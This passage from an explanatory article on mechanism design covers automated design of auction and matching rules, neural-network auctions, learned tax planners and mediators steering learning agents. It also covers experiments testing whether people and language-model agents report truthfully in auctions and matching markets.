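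On average, however, VCG often does far better than its worst case. If each of ten machines is equally likely to be the fastest at each of ten tasks, independently of the other tasks, the busiest machine gets about 2.7 tasks on average instead of all ten. Mu'alem also shows that if two tasks rarely have the same fastest machine, adding copies of every machine brings VCG's average finishing time as close as desired to the earliest possible finishing time of the original machines. Getting within 10% takes a number of copies of each machine proportional to 10m.

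## Can the coordinator compute its rules, or learn them while the players learn?

People worked out VCG, Myerson's auction and McAfee's double auction by hand, each for a whole class of problems and one particular goal. A coordinator with one specific problem can instead have a computer search for the best rules for it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed this in 2002 as automated mechanism design. In *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of his 2006 dissertation, Conitzer points out that this can get around the impossibility theorems, which show only that no mechanism works for every problem in a class. One may still exist for the coordinator's specific problem. If none does, the computer can find the rules that come closest to the coordinator's goal.

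### Design as a linear program

Suppose each player i has a short list of possible types θᵢ. The coordinator knows the probability P(θ) of each combination of types and the utility uᵢ(θᵢ, o) that each type gets from each outcome o. For every combination of reports θ, it must choose the probability x(θ, o) of each outcome and the payment πᵢ(θ) to each player, which is negative if the player pays. To get the highest average welfare, it maximises

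Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_o x(θ, o) Σᵢ uᵢ(θᵢ, o)

under these conditions, for every player i and every combination θ:

- Honesty: Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θ, o) + πᵢ(θ) ≥ Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θ′, o) + πᵢ(θ′), for every θ′ that differs from θ only in player i's report.
- Participation: Σ_o uᵢ(θᵢ, o) x(θ, o) + πᵢ(θ) ≥ 0.
- Strong budget balance: Σᵢ πᵢ(θ) = 0.
- Probabilities: the x(θ, o) are not negative and add up to 1 for each θ.

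The honesty condition here makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. If truthful reporting only has to be best on average (Bayesian incentive compatibility, or BIC), the coordinator averages both sides of the condition over the other players' types.

The formulas only multiply the unknowns, the x's and π's, by known numbers and add the results, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its size depends on the number of combinations of types. Two players with ten types each have 100 combinations, but ten such players have 10 billion. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) therefore limits its result to a fixed number of players, for which a computer can find the best mechanism in polynomial time if the coordinator may use lotteries.

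### A painting and a divorce

In Conitzer's small example, a divorcing couple owns a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either spouse, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse cares little about it with probability 80% and a lot with probability 20%.

| | Gets the painting | Joint ownership | The other gets it | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares little | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
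| Cares a lot | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The first-best is to give the painting to whoever cares more, for an average welfare of 37.3. But even a spouse who cares little would rather have the painting, so both would claim to care a lot. Conitzer's program computed the best rules under several sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Best rule | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is a dominant strategy, no lotteries or money | The husband always gets the painting | 21.6 |
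| Honesty is best on average, no lotteries or money | Joint ownership if neither claims to care a lot, burn the painting if both do, otherwise the one who does gets it | 32.5 |
| The same, with lotteries | A near-even draw if neither claims to care a lot, a 45% chance of burning if both do, otherwise the one who does gets it | 35.1 |
| Honesty is a dominant strategy, with payments but no lotteries | The one who cares more gets it, and the wife pays 2 whenever she claims to care a lot | 36.9 |

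Burning the painting helps because it makes exaggeration risky. Under the second rule, a husband who cares little and says so gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If he claims to care a lot, he gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. If the arbitrator chose joint ownership instead of burning, he would get 1.8 by lying.

An arbitrator who wants to earn as much as possible burns the painting when neither spouse cares much about it, and pays each of them 10 in compensation. This is still profitable, because if the husband could get the painting for 2 in that case, he would never pay 100 for it when he cared a lot and his wife didn't.

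The last rule in the table loses 0.4 on average because the wife's payments leave the couple. In this example, a balanced-budget rule avoids that loss by keeping payments between the spouses. The husband keeps the painting unless he reports caring little and his wife reports caring a lot, in which case she gets it and pays him 50. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, neither ever loses, and the painting always goes to someone who values it most. This works because each spouse has only two possible values, and one price separates them. With more types, there may be no such price, and the coordinator has to search for the best balanced rule.

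### A problem that stayed open from 2015 to 2026

A lottery is not always acceptable. For example, few courts would adopt a rule that burns a painting with a probability of 45%. If the coordinator must choose one outcome for certain, every x(θ, o) has to be 0 or 1, and the problem is no longer a linear program. With four outcomes and 100 combinations of types, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to assign outcomes. Software that handles whole-number variables can still solve small cases.

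Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best rule without lotteries or payments is NP-hard, even if only one player has private information. With payments and no need to balance the budget, the problem is easy because VCG solves it. Conitzer presented the case in between as an open problem in 2015. There, payments must sum to zero, the rule can't use lotteries, each player must have a dominant strategy, and no player can be worse off for joining.

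In 2026 he gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, as he recounts in *More on AI and math*. The model failed to download the file and spent a long time working on its own guess at the problem. Once it had the correct problem, it found cases where lotteries beat every deterministic rule, but did not solve the problem. Then his colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who does not work in this area, told the same model to try proving NP-hardness first. It produced a proof on its first attempt, after nearly an hour.

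Conitzer writes in *Even more on AI and math* that he found the proof hard to follow, but once he knew the answer, he wrote a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result. The result means that a coordinator that wants a balanced budget and no lotteries can't expect a fast exact method for large problems, even with only a few players. Several variants were still open when he wrote the article, such as those in which honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

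### Auctions with several items

Linear programs also become too large when players' types are detailed. Suppose two bidders have separate values for five items, and the coordinator allows ten possible values for each item. Each bidder has 100,000 types, so the program must choose an outcome for each of 10 billion pairs. A coarser list of values makes the program smaller, but Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *Automated Mechanism Design*, warn that bidders whose real values fall between the listed ones can gain by lying. Some methods repair this with limited loss, but only when honesty has to be best on average rather than in every case.

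Most of this work has focused on revenue, because Myerson's theory covers only one item. Suppose a single buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently. Selling the items separately raises at most 2 on average. Selling them only as a pair for 3 raises 2.25, because three-quarters of buyers value the pair at 3 or more. With other distributions, the best auction may involve lotteries, or even an infinite menu of them.

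*Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, October 2026) settles how hard the exact problem is when every bidder's value for every item comes from the same distribution and honesty must be a dominant strategy. When each item has only two possible values, the paper gives an explicit auction, for any number of bidders and items, that raises the most revenue possible, even compared with auctions that use lotteries. Each item goes to a bidder who reports a high value for it, if there is one. The items that nobody reports as high either stay unsold or all go to the bidder with the most items that only that bidder reports as high.

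If the list of possible values can be long, the problem becomes #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even with a single buyer, and also with only two items. To work out how much a bundle price will raise, for example, the coordinator must count the combinations of item values that add up to at least that price. Liu and colleagues build cases in which the best auction depends on that count. They also find that, for two items, a computer can quickly find the highest revenue if honesty only has to be best on average, but not if it must be a dominant strategy.

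A coordinator can simplify the search by considering only rules that are sure to be truthful. One family of such rules gives players fixed weights and outcomes fixed handicaps, as in Roberts's theorem. These rules generalise VCG, so with the right payments honesty is a dominant strategy for any handicaps and any positive weights. The coordinator can therefore choose the weights and handicaps that raise the most revenue on past data. In the example with two items, a handicap of 3 on selling the pair and a very large handicap on selling a single item amount to a price of 3 for the pair. But better truthful rules may exist outside this family, because Roberts's theorem doesn't apply when bidders care only about what they receive.

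### Training a neural network to run an auction

A neural network can represent many more rules, but most of them are not truthful. In 2019 Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and colleagues showed how to train one to be nearly truthful. The network takes all the bids and returns the probability that each bidder gets each item, along with a payment for each bidder. It sets each payment as a share, at most 100%, of what the bidder says its items are worth, so no honest bidder loses by joining.

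Training penalises the network for regret. In this work, a bidder's regret is the most it could gain by misreporting when the others' reports are fixed:

regretᵢ = max over v′ of [uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)],

where uᵢ is its utility at its true value vᵢ. The average is zero only if honesty is a dominant strategy, apart from cases that never occur. Take the earlier auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays half its report. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, the first bidder gains 0.4 by being honest and could gain almost 0.7 by reporting just above 0.2, so its regret is 0.3. Averaged over all values between 0 and 1, each bidder's regret is 0.125. In a second-price auction it is zero.

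The training program repeats three steps:

- It draws a batch of bidders' values from the known distribution or from past data.
- For each bidder, it starts from some false report and changes it little by little in whatever direction raises the bidder's utility. The gain at the end is its estimate of the regret.
- It changes the network's weights slightly to raise average revenue minus λ times the average regret. It increases λ over time, so that the remaining regret costs more and more.

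Where the best auction is known, the network raises about as much revenue. If one buyer's values for two items are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best menu charges 2/3 for either item alone and about 0.86 for both, and raises 0.549 on average. The trained network raised about the same, with an average regret below 0.001. For three bidders and ten items, where the best auction is unknown, it raised 5.54 with an average regret below 0.002, compared with 5.31 from running Myerson's best auction for each item separately.

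The revenue figures assume honest bids, but a rule with positive regret is not truthful, so the figures can exceed the most that any truthful auction can raise. The regret is also an estimate, since the search may miss the best lie, and a low average can hide a few bidders with a lot to gain by lying. Other networks avoid the problem by design. For a single buyer, the network can learn a menu of bundles and prices, and the program picks whatever is best for the buyer at its reported values. Lying can't get the buyer a better option, so the rule is exactly truthful.

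Curry and colleagues report that neural networks have produced the best known mechanisms for a range of problems, but they knew of no major auction that used such general methods. Firms have adopted narrower versions. Yahoo, for example, earned millions of dollars more by optimising a single parameter of its ad auctions.

### A planner that looks one step ahead

All these methods assume that players work out their best response to the final rules, but players that learn by trial and error keep changing their behavior while the coordinator adjusts its rules. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studies a planning program that watches two such players and adds rewards or punishments to their payoffs.

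Each player i has a single adjustable number θᵢ and cooperates with probability e^θᵢ/(1 + e^θᵢ). After each round it changes θᵢ in the direction that raises its own average payoff, which is Vᵢ from the game plus Vᵢᵖ from the planner:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ · ∂(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)/∂θᵢ,

where ηᵢ is the size of its learning steps. The planner wants a high total payoff V from the game itself. Its rewards are not part of V, so ordinary learning, which looks for a direct effect on V, would give it nothing to go on. It therefore predicts the players' next step and sets its rewards to increase

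V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∂V/∂θᵢ.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point whatever the other does, but raises the total by 2. If the planner makes cooperating b points more attractive, a player that cooperates with probability p changes its θ by ηp(1 − p)(b − 1). The total changes by 2p(1 − p) times that amount. This change always increases with b, and the players cooperate more once b is above 1.

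The players initially cooperated 25% of the time and played 4,000 rounds. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 points per player per round. In the other two games, mutual cooperation also brought 3 points and mutual defection 1.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Chance that both cooperate, without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
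| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Average added rewards per round | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

At first the planner mainly rewarded cooperation. Once the players nearly always cooperated, punishing the rare defections required less intervention, so the planner stopped giving rewards and its interventions shrank towards zero. It was still needed in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation collapsed without it because defecting was again each player's better choice. In Chicken, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium either, and without the planner one or both players went back to defecting, with very different results from run to run. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, so the players had no reason to leave it.

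The planner did worse when it could only move points from one player to the other. The chance of mutual cooperation was still 98.9% in Chicken, but 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. Transfers can't make mutual defection less attractive for both players at once, which keeps players out of the better equilibrium in the stag hunt.

The planner also knew exactly how the players' payoffs depended on their behaviour, which a real coordinator would not know. When it had to estimate this from the rounds it saw, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, and the added rewards rose to about 3 points per round. Mutual cooperation stayed high only in the stag hunt, at 96.0%, but the added rewards there rose to 4.89.

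The method was unreliable in a game with many moves. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried it on a version of the Coin Game with a 3 × 3 grid. A player got 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2 points. Players that pick up every coin therefore average zero. In five training runs of 250,000 games each, total rewards ended somewhat above zero, but the amount varied widely. In one run, one player did much worse than if both had picked up every coin. Baumann calls the training brittle and the results mixed. When Ivanov and colleagues later tested payments between learning agents in a larger Coin Game, the agents came much closer to full cooperation.

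### Changing the game instead of the learners

A coordinator that looks ahead needs a model of how the players learn. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) avoids needing one by changing the game so that cooperating is the best choice for any sensible learner. In Baumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of slightly more than 1 for each defection is enough.

In games with many moves, the planner can't read the right incentives from a table. IQ-Flow uses records of past play to estimate each action's long-run value, both for the group and for the player with the planner's incentives included. It then adjusts the incentives until the action that is best for the group is also best for the player. It needs no access to the players' internal settings or learning methods.

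Guresti and colleagues compared IQ-Flow with Incentive Designer, an earlier planner that tracks how its rewards will change the players' learning, in two standard test games. In Escape Room, some players must pull a lever, which earns them nothing, before others can leave through a door and collect a reward. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. IQ-Flow did better in both games, although the Cleanup test had only two players.

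New players also learned significantly better in Cleanup with a finished IQ-Flow planner than when each received the group's shared reward. The results come from small simulated worlds, and the method needs records of past play that cover the cooperative actions well enough to judge their value.

### Learned taxes

Governments can tax income, though they can't add rewards to every action. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce released in 2020, simulated workers gather materials, trade them and build houses for coins. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket and splits the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how to earn the most after tax, while the planner learns which rates bring the best result.

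The planner's score was productivity (total income) times equality, which runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose two workers end up with 10 and 30 coins. Productivity is 40 and equality is 0.5, so the score is 20. If higher taxes lead to incomes of 15 and 21, productivity falls to 36 but equality rises to 0.83, so the score is 30.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with no taxes, the US federal brackets and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula and beat the other two by more, even though the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income.

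The 16% gain is in productivity times equality, and the choice of that score is political. With two workers, this score is always twice the poorer worker's income, so the richer worker's income doesn't affect it. A planner with a different score would learn different taxes. The Saez formula also comes from a model in which workers choose only how much to earn, so it doesn't account for trade or for tax avoidance across years. Above all, the planner learned its rates from simulated workers, and real ones may respond differently.

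In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues replaced both the workers and the planner with language models. Up to a hundred worker agents chose how much to work, each with a prompt that described a person drawn from US census statistics. The planner agent proposed rates for the federal tax brackets and saw how the workers responded. Its taxes led to higher welfare than those set by the Saez formula. Prompts make it easy to give the workers varied and realistic backgrounds, but the result depends on whether a language model playing a nurse responds to a tax as a real nurse would.

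### Steering players whose regret vanishes

These planners come with experiments but no proof that they will work on other learners. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026; first version 2023) prove a guarantee that covers a wide range of learners. Their mediator watches a game repeat for T rounds and tries to get the players to settle on a particular equilibrium. It can pay the players but never fine them.

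Their only assumption about the players concerns regret. Here, unlike in auctions, regret means how much more a player would have earned in total by playing the best single strategy in every round. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Many standard learning methods have a total regret of about √T after T rounds.

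The mediator combines the insurance from k-implementation with a small bonus. In the earlier stag hunt, the insurance can be a promise of 3 to a hunter who hunts stag alone. If the other hunter chooses hare, stag then gives only the same payoff as hare, so the mediator also pays a bonus α to anyone who hunts stag.

Hunting hare now costs a hunter at least α in every round, and this loss adds to its regret. If its regret is at most √T, it can hunt hare at most √T/α times. A smaller bonus is cheaper but corrects mistakes more slowly, and a bonus of α = T^(−1/4) balances the two. Each hunter then gets at most α a round in bonuses, plus 3 in the rounds when the other hunts hare:

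| Rounds | Bonus α | Share of rounds in which a hunter hunts hare | Average payment per hunter and round | Total payment per hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | at most 10% | at most 0.40 | at most 4,000 |
| 1 million | 0.032 | at most 3.2% | at most 0.13 | at most 126,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | at most 1% | at most 0.04 | at most 4 million |

The average payment per round shrinks toward zero, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any mediator whose guarantee covers every no-regret learner. Consider a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and two equilibria, one bad and one good, and suppose the mediator has a total budget of 100. The players can stick to the bad equilibrium whenever the mediator's offers leave it an equilibrium. In any other round, some combination of actions must cost the mediator more than 0.5, and the players can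 choose it. This can happen fewer than 200 times before the money runs out. From then on the players can stay in the bad equilibrium, and their regret remains small throughout.

Baumann's planner nevertheless needed only a limited amount of money in the stag hunt, because its players changed their behaviour gradually and had no reason to change back. The proof covers players that return to the bad equilibrium together as soon as the payments stop. A coordinator that knows how its players learn can therefore manage with a smaller budget than one that knows only that their regret vanishes.

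Steering also works only towards an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to keep paying for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Games with several moves are harder to steer if the mediator sees only the moves that players make. The payment that insures a player may then be due only in a situation that rarely arises, so it has to be large. Zhang and colleagues give a version of the stag hunt with n players in which this payment must be more than n/2, although no payoff in the game is above 1. Steering is still possible if the mediator may raise its largest payment as the number of rounds, T, grows, but the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/8), much more slowly than in games where each player moves once. Ignoring constants, the average payment after 100 million rounds is 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a one-move game.

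If players have to randomise in the chosen equilibrium, payments alone may not be enough. The mediator must also send private recommendations, like the cards in Chicken, which let it steer players to any correlated equilibrium. If it sees the players' full strategies, it can also work out the best equilibrium while it steers, and the average payment then falls in proportion to T^(−1/6).

The mediator has to know the players' payoffs and a limit on their regret. For learning programs, the limit often comes from a proof about the algorithm, but language-model agents have no such proof. Chanwoo Park and colleagues found that language models' regret often vanished in repeated decisions, but that GPT-4's did not in some simple cases. Newer models may do better, but a mediator would have to measure their regret before relying on the guarantee.

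## Do people and AI agents respond as the theory predicts?

Every mechanism described so far relies on players finding and using their best strategy. This should be easiest when honesty is a dominant strategy, because a player then doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Yet many people misreport even then, including when their career depends on the result.

### Bidding for money in the laboratory

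In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li ran sealed second-price auctions with 72 Ohio State University students, who bid in groups of four for ten rounds. The prize was worth a different amount of money to each bidder, between $10 and $130, and each bidder knew only their own amount. The winner received their amount minus the second-highest bid, so each bidder's dominant strategy was to bid exactly their own amount, though the instructions didn't point this out.

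If everyone had bid honestly, the price in each auction would have been the second-highest value. The actual price differed from this value by an average of $8.04 in the first five rounds and $4.99 in the last five. These differences are large, since an honest winner's profit would have averaged about $4.

### Ranking places in real admissions

People might do better with more time, more advice and more at stake. Since 2014, Israel has assigned applicants to graduate programmes in psychology through a version of deferred acceptance in which honest ranking is a dominant strategy. Some programmes offer places both with and without funding, and applicants rank the two separately. Funding is prestigious and comes with no obligations, and applicants' rankings stay secret, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the unfunded place.

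In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could reveal this mistake. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked an unfunded place above the funded one in the same programme or left out the funded one, although the organisers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was best. The true rate of misreporting may be higher, because the researchers couldn't tell from a list whether the applicant had put their real favourite first.

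Hungary also uses deferred acceptance for college admissions. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of applicants there passed up a free chance at a tuition waiver. Most would not have received one anyway, but 12.3% to 18.7% of these choices cost applicants money, an average of $6,600 each.

In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested 1,714 US medical students shortly after they had submitted their lists for the residency match. The students entered a simulated match that used the same procedure, with five hospitals each worth a gift card of a different value, up to $50. Every student had some chance at every hospital, so listing the hospitals in order of value was the best way to earn money, but 23% of the students did not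 do this.

### Confusion or a different goal?

People may misreport because they don't see that honesty is best, or because they care about something the model leaves out, such as disappointment.

Suppose an applicant values programme X at 10 and programme Y at 8. She has a 10% chance of getting into X and is sure of a place at Y. Ranking X first gives her 8.2 on average, compared with 8 for ranking Y first. But if she ranks X first, she has a 90% chance of being rejected by her first choice. If she dislikes that rejection enough to lower her outcome's value by more than about 0.22, she does better to rank Y first. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that deferred acceptance does not make honesty a dominant strategy for people who feel this way about rejection.

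Hassidim and colleagues think confusion is the better explanation. Applicants who read the frequently asked questions were less likely to rank a funded place below an unfunded one. Among the American medical students, results on a reasoning test also helped predict who misreported.

Other evidence fits both explanations. Israeli applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to make the funding mistake. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* finds that applicants in Hungary pass up the waiver more often when it becomes harder to get. Applicants with little chance of success lose little by making a mistake, but they also have the most disappointment to avoid.

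The explanation matters to a coordinator because clearer advice or a simpler procedure should help people who are confused, but those who want to avoid disappointment may ignore even perfect advice. Either way, a government that treats the lists as true preferences will misjudge which programmes people want.

### Making the best strategy obvious

Li offers a way to tell which procedures people will find easy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever a player could first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. For a strategy S, an alternative S′ and any point I where they first differ, this means

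max uᵢ(S′ from I) ≤ min uᵢ(S from I),

where the maximum and minimum cover everything that the other players and chance might do. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

Group A values the telescope night at 10 and is bidding in an auction with a rising price. When the price is 6, A gets 0 if it quits and at least 0 if it stays and plans to quit at 10. Once the price passes 10, A still gets 0 if it quits, but staying can bring only a loss or 0. A can therefore see what to do at every price without thinking about the other groups.

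In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder A who values the night at 10 might bid 11, win at a price of 3, and gain 7. A might instead bid 10, lose, and gain 0. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, because the best result of overbidding is better than the worst result of honesty. Honesty is still dominant, but to see this, A has to compare the two bids for every bid that a rival might make.

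Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a player can recognise as dominant without case-by-case reasoning, knowing only the possible results of each choice. When each player either gets something or doesn't, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a "personal-clock auction", in which each player faces a personal price that only gets worse and can quit on fixed terms.

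### How much the obvious version helps

Li compared three pairs of procedures. In each pair, honest players would get the same results from both versions, but only one version was obviously strategy-proof. In the auctions, one group of students submitted sealed bids, while another group of 72 bid against a rising price. Both groups then played an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount.

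The third pair was two versions of a serial dictatorship, in which players choose among prizes in order of a priority score. In one version, they submitted ranked lists of four money prizes worth up to $1.25 each, and in the other they took turns picking. Li later repeated this game with 404 new participants, who played only once for prizes of up to $15.

| | Sealed bids or lists | Rising price or taking turns |
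|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, average price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Second-price auction, average price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, average price error, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship, games with a wrong result | 36% | 7% |
| Serial dictatorship played once for larger prizes, games with a wrong result | 40% | 8% |

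The auction results count against the idea that people overbid because they enjoy winning, since such people would also stay too long in a rising-price auction. The serial dictatorship results are less decisive, because the most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first, which someone who feared disappointment might also do.

Li's definition may not fully explain the smaller errors. In the rising-price auction, bidders could also see how many rivals remained. Bidders who submit sealed bids and then watch a rising-price auction carry them out also make much smaller errors, although honest bidding is no more obviously dominant for them than in an ordinary sealed auction.

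### What is lost by insisting on it

Some useful procedures, such as top trading cycles, have no obviously strategy-proof version, even though honesty is a dominant strategy in them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo each own a flat and want to swap. Each points to the owner of the flat they like best, anyone in a closed loop trades, and the rest repeat the process.

Now suppose the coordinator asks Ann first, and she likes Ben's flat best, then Cleo's, then her own. If she is honest, Ben and Cleo may want each other's flats, which leaves Ann with her own. If she names Cleo's flat instead, Cleo may want Ann's, and they swap. So the best result of lying, which is at least as good as getting Cleo's flat, is better than the worst result of honesty, which is keeping her own. Whoever goes first faces the same problem, so no version of the procedure for three or more people is obviously strategy-proof.

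Stable matching has the same limitation, so the residency match can't remove the need for case-by-case reasoning without giving up stability. In auctions of several items, requiring obvious strategy-proofness can also prevent the highest total value from being reached. But if the items are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the highest total value on average.

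The property also doesn't cover every kind of difficulty. Li notes that giving the right answers is an obviously dominant strategy in any multiple-choice mathematics quiz.

### Language models in matching markets

Language models might find case-by-case reasoning easier than people do. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent knew the rules and everyone's preferences. The team ran each combination of five sets of preferences and three scenarios (jobs, high schools and nurseries) 100 times.

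Three of the five mechanisms make honesty a dominant strategy for applicants: deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles. The other two, the Boston mechanism and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, do not. The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance finds applicants who displaced someone else from a place and later lost it themselves, removes that place from their lists and runs deferred acceptance again.

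| Mechanism | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Honest reports by people | Honest reports by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The comparisons in the first two rows use the same preferences and nearly the same instructions. The human figures in the other rows come from experiments with different instructions, so those comparisons are rougher. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted procedure than under ordinary deferred acceptance, although honesty is a dominant strategy only under ordinary deferred acceptance. The models were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as the theory predicts.

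The models often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and usually got a better place when they did. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, misreporting often left them worse off, even in markets where some misreport would have helped. The more complicated rules also led the models to make mistakes when honest reporting was the dominant strategy. With top trading cycles, honest reports would always have produced an efficient result for the applicants, but in some job-market settings the models reached an efficient result less than half the time.

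Honest reports were also about 4 percentage points less common on average in the job story than in the school and nursery stories, although the underlying problem was the same. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.2.

The agents reached a stable matching less often without a mechanism. When the team paired them at random to negotiate in free conversation, they reached one at most 60% of the time in any setting, compared with at least 86% under deferred acceptance. Free negotiation came close to deferred acceptance in a few settings when applicants could choose whom to talk to.

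The models sometimes named the mechanism or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. Some of their honesty may therefore come from textbooks in their training data. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their rules so that models can learn them. A coordinator that invents a new rule can't count on this prior knowledge until the models have seen an explanation of the rule.

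### Language models in auctions and negotiations

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. Each model played 30 sealed auctions in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. The agent with the highest value won every time, but only Llama 4 Scout was reliably honest, with a winning bid of exactly 90 in every auction. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

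These errors cost the smaller model nothing, because any bid above 65 would have won at the same price. But if a rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction and forgone a gain of 10. A coordinator that checked only whether the right bidder won would have missed these errors.

Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average share of the maximum that the agents achieved when they reached a deal.

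| | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did little better than an even split. The fixed format led to a deal every time and helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades. The checker, which rejected messages that broke the rules, made the results less variable for Llama 3.1 8B but barely changed them for Llama 4 Scout. In a harder test, three agents had to agree on how to divide five tasks, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect their setup partly caused these failures.

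Public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, test whether payments can bring about cooperation. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which language-model agents contribute in turn, with rewards set so that cooperation by all of them is an equilibrium. This result assumes that agents look ahead and maximise their own reward. In the earlier hidden-effort experiment, three models behaved nearly this way, but Claude Fable 5 usually cooperated at its own expense. A coordinator that assumes selfish agents could therefore pay for cooperation it would have received anyway.

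### How far the results carry over

One model's rate of honesty is a poor predictor of another's. The two Llama models behaved very differently in the same auction, although they come from the same company. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, while the reverse was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between very different rules are more consistent across models. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were most honest under random serial dictatorship and deferred acceptance, and least honest under the Boston mechanism.

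Results may not hold even for the same model with different settings. Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its extra reasoning switched off and tested only small markets with fixed preferences. They warn against applying their findings to all language models.

Small samples also limit what a perfect score can show. A model that lied in one auction out of ten would still bid honestly in 30 auctions in a row about 4% of the time. The strongest bidder had the same value in all 30 auctions, so the results show little about how the model would bid with other values or against closer rivals.

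Measurements of honesty can be wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao's program initially read the first number in each of Llama 4 Scout's answers as its bid, but the bid was the last number, so an honest model looked dishonest. The program also counted three failed negotiations for Llama 3.1 8B, but the transcripts showed that two had ended in a deal.

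## Can players or the coordinator itself cheat the mechanism?

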